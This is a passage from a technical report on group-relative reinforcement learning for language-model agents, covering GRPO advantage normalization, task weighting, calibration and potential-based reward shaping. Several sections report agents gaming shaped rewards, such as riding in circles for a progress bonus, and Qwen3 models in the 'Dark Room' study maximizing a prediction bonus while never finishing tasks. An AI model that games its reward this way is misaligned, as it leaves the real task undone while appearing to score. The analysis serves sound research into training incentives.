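PPO with its critic did substantially better than all the alternatives on every task except CartPole, and the alternatives performed much like one another. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that too many updates caused the decline, and note that they had not tuned PPO's settings.

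PPO with a critic updated its weights after every 128 steps in each environment, while the versions without a critic updated only after complete episodes. PPO therefore made more updates from the same million steps in long tasks, which may account for part of its lead. The difference in discounting probably matters less, because PPO performed similarly with γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 in an additional test, except on HalfCheetah, where 0.99 was better.

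Setting γ = 1 did little harm to GRPO in most environments, although γ = 0.99 was often the best value. The team had expected γ = 1 to hurt GRPO on long tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, where GRPO did best at about γ = 0.9 and worst at γ = 1. None of the versions without a critic learned this task at γ = 1.

De Oliveira and colleagues explain the exception by noting that HalfCheetah was the only one of the five tasks in which an episode could not end early. Where episodes can end early, good and bad attempts differ clearly, so even one score per episode is informative. In HalfCheetah, rewards for good and bad movements add up over the whole episode, so the total is a poor measure of any single movement.

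Early termination is a plausible explanation, but the team did not test it separately, and HalfCheetah also differs from the other tasks in its movements and rewards. The role of the discount is also hard to interpret. The published formula gives each episode a single score. If that score were discounted from the first step, γ = 0.9 would make it depend mostly on roughly the first ten steps, which seems an unlikely way to learn to run. The software may instead have calculated a separate return for each step.

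Groups of eight usually did better than groups of 16 to 64, even after the team adjusted for the number of updates. But in CANOPY's results on AppWorld, 32 siblings did far better than eight. The control experiments grouped episodes from parallel environments with random starting states, so luck at the start could decide which episode scored higher, whereas sibling rollouts of a language model share a prompt and a starting state. De Oliveira and colleagues add that language-model training usually has a clear final reward and a capable pretrained model. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a critic contributes when rewards arrive throughout an episode than of how GRPO performs on coding tasks.

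### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The argument against the worry about siblings assumes that a rollout can't change its siblings' rewards. That assumption fails when a trainer rewards a response for ranking above the others in its group, for differing from them, or for covering an answer they missed.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what the update does with such rewards. They write K for the group size and assume that the reward treats all siblings alike. The leave-one-out advantage of response k is its own reward minus the sum of its siblings' rewards divided by K − 1. Averaged over everything except response k itself, this becomes

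(expected reward of response k) − (1/(K − 1)) · (expected total reward of its siblings)

With ordinary rewards, the second term doesn't depend on response k, so it drops out like any other baseline. It stays in the update when the reward depends on the group, because it then changes with the response. A response's effect on its siblings' rewards therefore has a weight of −1/(K − 1) in the update, compared with +1 in the gradient of the group's average reward and 0 in an update without a baseline.

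Training in effect pushes each response to maximize its own reward minus the average reward of its siblings. These differences add up to zero across the group, so Gao and colleagues describe the training as a zero-sum tournament. The comparison with grading on a curve is accurate here, because a response gains by lowering its siblings' rewards.

When K = 2, subtracting the group mean gives the first response an advantage of (r₁ − r₂)/2. The sibling's reward therefore has a weight of −1 relative to the response's own reward, so a gain for the sibling counts as an equal loss. Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and each earns a bonus of 0.5 if they differ. Both get 1.3 if they differ and 0.8 if they are identical. The advantages are zero in either case, so the diversity bonus has no effect on training.

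Larger groups recover part of such a bonus, but always less than half of its proper weight: a third with four responses and three-sevenths with eight. For a symmetric bonus like this one, tripling the bonus compensates at K = 4, but no multiplier helps at K = 2. A published method called DARLING encourages diversity by multiplying each answer's quality by its distance from the others, and no multiplier fully corrects that kind of reward.

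Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the distribution of answers in many countries. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so that its answers would vary as much as the population's. The reward for an answer was twice the share of that country's respondents who gave it, minus the fraction of siblings that gave it.

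Suppose 60 per cent of a country's respondents chose A and 40 per cent B. With two samples, the penalty for giving the same answer applies to both or to neither, so it cancels out. Both advantages are zero if the answers agree, while A has an advantage of +0.2 and B one of −0.2 if they differ. Training can therefore only push the model towards A, although the reward was meant to produce a 60–40 split (own calculation).

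The trained model did collapse onto the majority answer. On 97 per cent of test items, at least 90 per cent of its samples agreed. The table gives the squared error between the model's answers and the human distribution after 200 training steps, on questions held out from training. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

| Training method | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (mean subtraction only) | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
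| No group baseline | 0.13 | not run | not run |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO as a correction. It credits each response with the change it makes to the group's reward, found by comparing the full group with the group without that response. With two samples, removing one leaves no group to compare, so Team-GRPO estimates the missing value from the other sample and the rest of the batch. The researchers did not run the version without a baseline on larger groups because that version's expected update doesn't depend on group size.

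The problem also appeared in open-ended writing, where the model was rewarded for quality and diversity. With two samples per prompt, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers among ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it slightly to 4.56. GRPO's first answers scored higher (9.04 against 8.51) because the model had converged on its best single answer. These experiments used single responses rather than long agent rollouts, but the derivation applies to both.

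Competition between siblings is less of a problem when the reward is meant to rank them. If each response's reward is its win rate against its siblings, the group's total reward is fixed, so maximizing that total would provide no training signal. The signal comes from the competition between responses, and the result depends on whether the judge ranks better responses higher.

Sibling rollouts can also affect one another by accident. Suppose eight rollouts share a test server, and one rollout's action crashes it for the others. Each sibling that fails as a result lowers the group mean by 1/8, which raises the advantage of the rollout that caused the crash by the same amount. If the crash does not reduce that rollout's own reward, training makes the action more likely (own calculation). Running each rollout in its own sandbox prevents this.

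## Dividing by the group's spread and discarding unanimous groups

If one of eight rollouts fixes a hard bug, that success has an advantage of +0.875 after mean subtraction. Dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, 0.331, raises the advantage to +2.65. On an easier bug that four of the eight rollouts fix, the division raises a success's advantage from +0.5 to +1. The division roughly triples the advantage on the hard bug but only doubles it on the easier one, so the hard bug gets more relative weight than it would if training maximized the average success probability.

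### The arcsine objective

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, worked out what training maximizes instead when rewards are 1 or 0 and groups are large. Let p be the model's success probability on one task.

1. In a large group, the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). A single rollout barely affects either number, so both act as constants.
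2. The expected update is then E[(r − p) · ∇ log π] / √(p(1 − p)). The baseline p drops out, which leaves ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), where ∇p is the gradient of the success probability.
3. The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p), or 1/√(p(1 − p)).
4. By the chain rule, the update is therefore the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p).

With mean subtraction alone, the implied objective is the average of p over the training tasks. With the division, it is the average of 2·arcsin(√p). (The derivation leaves out clipping, the penalty for moving away from a reference model, and any averaging over a rollout's length.)

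The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the task's weight in training, meaning the value of a small improvement on that task. It is 2 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves either 5 or 95 per cent of the time, so the division favours tasks the model almost always solves as much as ones it almost always fails.

The arcsine rises with p, so on a single task the same policy maximises both objectives. With several tasks, the objectives can rank policies differently when improving success on one task lowers it on another. Suppose an update would raise success on a 5 per cent task by one percentage point and lower it on a 50 per cent task by two. Average success would fall, but the arcsine objective would rise, because 4.6 × 1 is more than 2 × 2 (own calculation).

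A high task weight doesn't necessarily produce a large update, because ∇p is often small on very hard tasks. Bay and Yearick use a simple model in which one adjustable number controls success on each task. In this model, the update is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it, and both are largest at a success rate of 50 per cent. They applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Problems with success rates below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent accounted for 13.9 per cent of the total update without the division and 24.7 per cent with it.

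A trainer can also choose the objective first and derive the weighting from it. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that for any smooth function F(p) of the success rate p, multiplying the mean-subtracted advantages by the slope of F at the group's success rate approximately maximizes F. For example, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. Its slope is 5.6 at p = 0.05 and nearly zero at p = 0.95, so this objective gives extra weight to hard tasks but not to nearly solved ones.

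### Groups of realistic size

Training groups are often too small for the large-group formula. Bay and Yearick derived the exact update for a group of G rollouts with k successes:

update = σ · (average of ∇ log π over successes − average of ∇ log π over failures), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G

σ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead. The difference in brackets averages ∇p/(p(1 − p)) whatever k is, so the task weight for a group of any size is the average of σ divided by p(1 − p).

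With eight siblings, the task weight is 1.86 at a 50 per cent success rate and 2.47 at 5 per cent. The hard task therefore counts only a third more, compared with 2.3 times as much in very large groups. At that ratio, the update in the example above, which lost two points on one task to gain one on another, would no longer be worthwhile. With two or three siblings, the distortion disappears because every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so the division multiplies all updates by the same constant (own calculations).

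Small groups rarely contain a success on a hard task. When the success probability is 5 per cent, a group of eight produces on average only 54 per cent of the large-group update, according to Bay and Yearick, and reaching 95 per cent of that update takes 69 siblings. When the success probability is 50 per cent, 11 are enough.

### Unanimous groups

As with CANOPY's hardest tasks, a group contributes nothing if its rollouts all succeed or all fail. The probability of such a unanimous group is

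pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance that a group of eight attempts is unanimous, with all succeeding or all failing, is 0.8 per cent for a task with success probability p = 0.5 and 66 per cent for one with p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous, as would 17 per cent of groups of 64. They call 11.2 per cent of the problems irreducible because the Llama model solved them in all or none of its 64 recorded attempts. That label is too strong, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem is more likely than not to fail all 64 attempts (own calculation).

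Unanimous groups waste computing time but don't in themselves bias the mean-subtracted update. Its average over all groups, including those that contribute zero, is still proportional to ∇p. The objective changes if the trainer keeps redrawing groups for the same task until one contains both successes and failures. A task with a 5 per cent success rate then contributes to every update in which it appears, instead of about a third of them, so its weight roughly triples.

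The table shows the resulting task weights (own calculation from Bay and Yearick's formula). Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate can absorb a common factor. A task at 95 per cent has the same weight as one at 5 per cent, and a task at 99 per cent has the same weight as one at 1 per cent.

| Success probability | Mean subtraction only | Division, very large groups | Division, 8 siblings | Division, 8 siblings, redrawn until mixed |
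|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 33.8 |

Redrawing can thus distort the objective more than the division does, though some trainers want this effect. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, propose sampling each task until it produces a set number of successes. A task then gets rollouts in proportion to 1/p, where p is its success rate, which they present as a way to maximize the average of log p. They argue that many unanimous groups reflect too few samples rather than impossible tasks. In their example, a small Qwen mathematics model solved 26.5 per cent of problems in one attempt, but 81.3 per cent at least once in 256 attempts. They report that their methods learned up to twice as fast as GRPO with the same total number of samples.

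### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Dr. GRPO drops the division by the group's spread, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, calls this a "question-level difficulty bias". The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Dr. GRPO instead divides the sum over tokens by a fixed constant.

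When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, its answers grew less with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter, without a loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division and the length averaging, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of removing the division. The change in length averaging seems the more likely cause of the difference in length.

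*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but discards unanimous groups and refills the batch with newly drawn tasks instead of redrawing the same ones. A task with a 5 per cent success rate then passes the filter about a third of the time, which offsets the tripled weight of each group that passes. On average, tasks have the same relative weights as in plain GRPO, but the updates are larger because every group in the batch contributes (own calculation, ignoring length averaging).

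| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unanimous groups | Stay in the batch, contribute nothing | Stay in the batch, contribute nothing | Replaced by groups from other tasks |
| Length | Averages over each rollout's tokens | Divides by a constant | Averages over all tokens in the group |
| Objective in large groups, apart from length effects | Average of 2·arcsin(√p) | Average of p | As GRPO, with larger steps |

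The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, adding its changes one at a time. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. The other changes, including new clipping limits and a different treatment of overlong answers, raised the score to 42 per cent, and replacing unanimous groups then raised it to 50. The last gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order. Replacing groups also required more rollouts per update, but the team argues that this adds little time because a few very long answers usually determine how long a batch takes.

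Bay and Yearick compared the three rules in a simulation of 6,000 tasks with eight siblings each. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the tasks had an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Their version of DAPO, which appears to redraw groups for the same task, learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation gives every task its own adjustable number, so improving on one task never makes another worse. Rewards of 1 or 0 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages in any mixed group. If GRPO and Dr. GRPO used the same learning rate, part of GRPO's lead came from larger steps.

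### A bias within mixed groups

In a mixed group of eight rollouts, at least one has succeeded, so the mean reward is at least 0.125. If the true success probability p is 5 per cent, using the mean as the baseline sets it too high in every mixed group. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved more generally, in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, that among mixed groups, subtracting the mean gives rollouts too low an advantage on average when p is below one half and too high an advantage when p is above it, with no bias at exactly one half. They also showed that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

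For the task with a 5 per cent success rate, a success in a mixed group receives an average advantage of 0.83, below its true advantage of 0.95 (own calculation). Yang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn too little from hard tasks and too much from easy ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the bias alone. They state themselves that the average error is zero over all groups, including unanimous ones. Successes also make up about 15 per cent of a mixed group, compared with 5 per cent of an average group. Each success receives slightly too little credit, but the group's whole update is 2.6 times the true gradient for that task (own calculation). Unanimous groups contribute nothing, so averaging over all groups gives the true gradient, apart from the usual factor of (G − 1)/G.

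Their remedy keeps a running estimate of the model's ability and uses it to adjust advantages according to task difficulty. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. Extra emphasis on hard tasks may well help a model learn, but that gain would come from choosing a different objective, so it would not show that the original average update was wrong.

### Three boxes and one guess

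Task weights don't change which policy is best if the agent can tell its tasks apart and its network is flexible enough to handle each one separately. The best policy then maximizes success on every task, and maximizing any increasing function of p gives the same policy. Many agents can tell tasks apart by reading the prompt, running the tests or opening a few files.

Sometimes the agent has to commit before it can find out which task it faces. Suppose a key is in one of three boxes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The agent may open only one box, and the prompt is the same wherever the key is. Each possible location is in effect a separate task, and the agent's success probability on that task is the probability that it opens that box.

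To maximize expected success, the agent should always open the first box, which works 40 per cent of the time. Now suppose that all siblings in a group face the same hidden location, that groups are very large, and that the trainer divides by the standard deviation. The objective is then

0.4 · 2·arcsin(√x₁) + 0.3 · 2·arcsin(√x₂) + 0.3 · 2·arcsin(√x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the probabilities of opening each box. At the best interior point, moving a little probability from one box to another makes no difference, so 0.4/√(x₁(1 − x₁)) has to equal 0.3/√(x₂(1 − x₂)), and likewise for the third box. The solution is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The objective is 1.272 there and 1.257 for always opening the first box, but the agent now finds the key only 38 per cent of the time. The arcsine rises steeply near zero, so a small chance of success in a world where the agent always failed is worth more than the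 success it gives up elsewhere.

If the trainer hides the key separately for each sibling, all siblings have the same success probability, 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃. The arcsine of a single probability increases with that probability, so always opening the first box is best again.

| Training set-up | Best chances of opening the three boxes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Shared location, mean subtraction only | 100%, 0%, 0% | 40% |
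| Shared location, division, very large groups | 80%, 10%, 10% | 38% |
| Shared location, division, 8 siblings | 100%, 0%, 0% | 40% |
| Shared location, division, 8 siblings, redrawn until mixed | 61%, 19.5%, 19.5% | 36% |
| New location for each sibling, division | 100%, 0%, 0% | 40% |

The results for the boxes are this report's own calculations. With eight or 32 siblings, dividing by the group's spread isn't enough on its own to make the agent hedge. Redrawing groups for the same hidden location until they are mixed does make it hedge, even with eight. These results describe the best policy under each objective, which training may not reach. For example, once an agent always opens the first box, every group is unanimous and the agent stops learning.

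For coding agents, the rollouts in a group normally share a hidden location in this sense, since they all start from the same files and face the same tests. An instruction might not say whether a function should return an empty list or raise an error, while the hidden tests accept only one. Or the turn limit might let the agent investigate only one of three possible causes of a bug. In such cases, dividing by the group's spread can favour occasionally trying the less likely option. If the agent has enough turns to check all three causes, it can identify the task within the rollout, and both objectives favour the search.

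### Forecasts that share one outcome

Shared luck affects language models trained to forecast, but there dividing by the group's spread makes the model overconfident instead of making it hedge. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The forecasts in a group differed but were scored against the same outcome.

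Suppose the event has a 70 per cent chance and the siblings' forecasts lie close to some value x. If the event happens, raising a forecast slightly gains reward at a rate of 1/x. If it doesn't, the same change loses reward at a rate of 1/(1 − x). Without the division, the average push on the forecast is

0.7/x − 0.3/(1 − x)

which is zero at x = 0.7, the correct forecast. But the rewards within a group also spread in proportion to 1/x when the event happens and to 1/(1 − x) when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels both rates and leaves a push of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 at every x. The correct forecast is no longer a stopping point, and x keeps rising towards 1 (own calculation, for large groups with similar forecasts).

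The same thing happened in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, where dividing by the group's spread pushed forecasts to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available. Bereket and Leskovec also trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions barely changed, from 67 to 68 per cent, so a trainer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

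Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that, in large groups, dividing by the group's spread makes training act as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome. Depending on the rewards, this can make forecasts too extreme or too cautious, or shift probability between outcomes. The result also applies to tool-using agents like theirs, which searches dated news articles before it forecasts, though the proof takes the articles it has found as given. In their tests, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the most likely outcome was right, so they trained their agent with mean subtraction alone.

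Gao and colleagues point out that with only two siblings, dividing by the group's spread preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so a forecast that is slightly better than its sibling gets the same advantage as one that is far better. This loses nothing when rewards are 0 or 1, because every nonzero difference has the same size.

### Fixed task weights in classic meta-RL

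In classic meta-RL, the designer chooses a distribution of tasks and the objective averages returns over it. If one kind of maze appears twice as often as another, it counts twice as much throughout training, however well the agent does there. A target worth 10 points also adds ten times as much to the average as a target worth 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this effect of reward size, so a task with rewards of 0 and 10 produces the same advantages as one with rewards of 0 and 1. The task's weight depends instead on the agent's current success rate. It falls as the success rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent, then increases again as the rate approaches 100.

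Ordinary reinforcement learning also often normalizes advantages, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that it typically does so across the whole batch. All tasks in the batch then share one divisor, which changes the step size but not the tasks' relative weights.

The boxes are a closer model of classic meta-RL than of most language-model training, because a meta-RL agent starts every trial without knowing which task it faces. At the first step, the agent has to hedge between all the possible mazes or slot machines, weighted by the fixed task distribution. If a trainer grouped many trials on the same hidden maze and divided by their spread, those weights would shift with the agent's success rate, which could change where it searches first. Lin and colleagues' method subtracts only the mean, so it keeps the original task weights.

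## Shaped rewards under each scheme

An agent that rarely finds the target or fixes the bug learns little from its reward. Trainers therefore sometimes add a shaped reward, a bonus for intermediate progress such as getting closer to the target or passing one more test. The agent may then learn to collect the bonus instead of finishing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that received a bonus for progress towards a goal while learning to ride a bicycle. It learned to ride in circles, because it gained the bonus when riding towards the goal and lost nothing when riding away.

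### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that agents can't exploit in this way. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state a number, for example a higher one closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 0 on the far side of the bicycle's circle and 1 on the side nearest the goal. Without a discount, riding to the near side earns 1 and riding back loses 1, so a full circle earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 and one step each way, the bonuses are +0.9 and −1. The −1 comes a step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and the full circle again earns nothing.

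Over a longer sequence of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel in the same way. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The agent cannot influence the starting state, so if the final-state term is zero, the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In an endless task with γ below 1, the final-state term goes to zero as long as Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. For example, if Φ is the share of tests that pass, a bug-fixing agent that stops with 60 per cent passing then loses 0.6 on its last step.

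Ng and colleagues also proved that no other bonus for moving between states preserves the optimal policy in every task, apart from a rescaling of the original reward. Other bonuses can still preserve it in a particular task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how a milestone bonus can make an agent prefer a different route, even if the agent can collect it only once, and how a bonus at every step can make the agent put off finishing. The step penalty in RL²'s maze isn't in potential form either, since a shorter route incurs a smaller total penalty.

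A bonus that cancels out can still help because of when it arrives. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) argues that the real advantage of shaping is in credit assignment. In the earlier example, a bug-fixing agent has a 25 per cent chance of success at the start, 60 per cent after a useful diagnostic and 10 per cent without it. If Φ is this chance and γ = 1, running the diagnostic earns +0.35 immediately, whatever patch follows. More generally, if Φ is a perfect critic's prediction, one step's reward plus bonus equals δ, the one-step prediction error in Generalized Advantage Estimation. The trainer can then judge an action by its immediate result, although the objective still covers the whole task.

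### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

A maze agent at the entrance in its second episode may or may not know where the target is. Its position is the same in both cases, so a potential based on position can't reward it for having found out. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, solve this by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history h:

F(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

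A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) describes a learning problem using a state that includes everything the agent has observed so far. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate it with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 per meal. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5, and the bush has a one-in-ten chance of offering food worth 150 per meal and otherwise offers nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420 and checking the bush first is worth 600. If the caterpillar already knew what the bush held, its expected return from the weed would be about 662 (own calculation). The extra 62 is the value of the information, and a potential based on location alone can't represent it.

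The BAMDP shaping theorem extends the 1999 result to meta-RL, where the best learning strategy is the one with the highest expected return over the distribution of tasks. The best strategy for the shaped rewards is guaranteed to be best for the original ones if and only if the bonus has the form above. The proof of the "if" direction again relies on cancellation, which leaves only the potential of the initial history. The guarantee extends to near-optimal strategies, because a strategy falls short of the best shaped return and the best original return by the same amount.

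Only the outer loop receives the bonus in this setting. The agent's memory contains the original rewards, so the bonus doesn't affect what the agent infers about the task. Lidayan and colleagues also warn against cancelling the bonus at the end of every episode, as an earlier method did, because what an agent learns in one episode can still be useful in the next. A potential that measures information should therefore return to zero only at the end of a multi-episode trial.

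### The two-arm experiment

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a bandit with two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, in random order. They trained a recurrent network, which had ten pulls per trial, using a policy gradient with a critic and γ = 0.8. They measured cumulative regret, which is 0 for always pulling the better arm and 4 for random play, and averaged it over ten training runs for each version.

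- Without shaping, the agents at first switched between arms too much and learned only gradually to settle on one.
- With a potential equal to the number of pulls of the first arm that had paid, agents reached low regret sooner and still ended up with the optimal strategy.
- With the same number of pulls as a plain bonus, agents stuck too firmly to the first arm that paid and never reached the optimal regret.

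The plain bonus fails when the worse arm is the first to give a reward. If the agent pulls arms at random until one gives a reward, this happens in about one trial in ten (own calculation). The agent then earns more bonus by staying with the worse arm, whatever rewards that arm gives later.

In potential form, later negative bonuses cancel the earlier positive ones. Suppose an arm gives a reward on the first pull and the agent pulls it all ten times. The bonuses start at +0.8, +0.6 and +0.4, fall to −0.8 on the ninth pull, and end with −9 on the tenth, when the potential returns to zero. Their discounted sum is exactly zero (own calculation).

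The plain bonus was also very large, which makes the comparison somewhat less informative. The description suggests that the agent received the running count after every pull. If so, one extra early pull of the first winner raised every later bonus by 1, while choosing the better arm raises the expected reward of a pull by only 0.8. A much smaller plain bonus might have done no damage, whereas the theorem covers potential-based bonuses of any size.

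A safe bonus can still fail to speed up learning. In another experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, a car had to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A plain bonus for distance from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Rewriting the bonus in potential form removed this incentive but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far did help.

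### Cancellation between siblings

A language model's context is also a history, so a designer could define a potential on a rollout's transcript, such as the share of possible causes the agent has ruled out. But plain GRPO gives each rollout a single score. If γ = 1, the final potential is zero, and all rollouts in a group start from the same state, then each rollout's total bonus is −Φ(start), and subtracting the group mean removes it.

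The table applies this to the diagnostic example, with Φ equal to the chance of success (own calculation).

| Rollout | Bonus for the first action | Bonus for the patch | Total bonus | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic, good patch | +0.35 | −0.60 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Diagnostic, bad patch | +0.35 | −0.60 | −0.25 | 0 |
| No diagnostic, bad patch | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |

The last two rollouts receive different individual bonuses that add up to the same total. Shaping also leaves the group's standard deviation unchanged, so each rollout gets the same advantage as it would without shaping. If every rollout in the group fails, the group still provides no learning signal. A potential-based bonus can therefore help only if the trainer assigns credit step by step.

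Some of this cancellation also occurs in classic meta-RL. If the trainer uses complete returns, shaping subtracts Φ(hₜ) from the return of the action at step t, and Φ(hₜ) drops out of the expected update like any other baseline (own calculation). Subtracting it can still make the update less noisy. If the trainer relies on an imperfect critic for later rewards, shaping can change the average update, because some bonuses count directly while the critic predicts the later deductions. RL²'s bandit training, with λ = 0.3, relied heavily on such predictions.

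The cancellation in GRPO fails if the discounts don't match. If a designer calculates the bonuses with γ = 0.99 but the trainer adds them up without a discount, each intermediate state reduces the sum by 1 per cent of its potential. A rollout that passes through 100 states with a potential of 0.5 loses 0.5, so the bonus penalizes spending time in promising states (own calculation).

Designers can also choose to keep the final potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that setting it to zero gives all attempts that miss the goal the same return. Its method therefore keeps the final potential, giving up the guarantee to learn faster. Under GRPO, the siblings' total bonuses would then differ according to the potentials of their final states. If Φ is the share of tests passed, this amounts to partial credit at the end of the rollout.

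### A small bonus in a group that fails

Once siblings have different total bonuses, dividing by the group's standard deviation can make even a tiny bonus matter as much as success. Suppose four siblings all fail and have bonus scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which the trainer multiplies by a coefficient c before adding them to the reward. The mean is 0.5c and the standard deviation is 0.224c. The coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels (own calculation):

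| Coefficient | After mean subtraction | After division as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.1 | −0.03, −0.01, +0.01, +0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.001 | −0.0003, −0.0001, +0.0001, +0.0003 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

In practice, the software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a small enough coefficient does shrink the advantages. If the constant is 0.000001, the coefficient has to be about that small before the advantages shrink much.

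A single success in the group largely removes the problem. If the sibling with a score of 0.8 also fixes the bug and earns a reward of 1, and c = 0.1, the advantages are −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and +1.73. The gap in advantage between the siblings with scores of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.09, compared with 1.79 when all four fail. But on a task with a 5 per cent success rate, 81 per cent of groups of four contain no success (own calculations).

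### The "Dark Room" study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, shows how badly a shaped reward can fail. Wang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with groups of four rollouts, up to 50 steps per rollout and a reward of 10 for success. At each step the model also predicted some features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the model received a reward of 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step.

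Over a whole rollout, these bonuses add up to at most 0.1, one hundredth of the reward for success. They resemble potential-based shaping, but the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover them, because the potential scores the agent's own predictions rather than the state of the task, and because the final potential was not zero.

All eleven runs that kept both this bonus and the ordinary division by the standard deviation failed. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting their observations perfectly but used all 50 steps and never completed a task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

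| Model size (parameters) | Highest success with the bonus | Training step when success reached zero | Success without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.8% | 30 | 20.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% | 85 | 49.5% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% | 65 | 32.8% |

(The 32.8 per cent for the largest model is probably too low, since it scored 45.0 per cent in a larger test.)

Wang then retrained the 4-billion-parameter model from the start, keeping the bonus but using mean subtraction without the division, and success rose from 0 to 51.6 per cent. Mean subtraction without the bonus gave 52.6 per cent, so the bonus no longer did harm but did not improve the final result. Reducing the bonus coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 while keeping the division made no difference, as expected from the cancellation. Training with groups of 8 and 16 also failed.

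The software made the problem worse by normalizing individual steps instead of whole rollouts. It calculated one mean and one standard deviation over as many as 200 steps from the four rollouts. Advantages always stay below 2 in a group of four numbers, but they can reach about 14 in a group of 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every rollout had failed. Normalizing steps also undermines the protection that cancellation provides. The previous prediction score is already fixed when the model acts, so judging a step by its own bonus in effect rewards an accurate prediction now, and any later loss counts against a later step.

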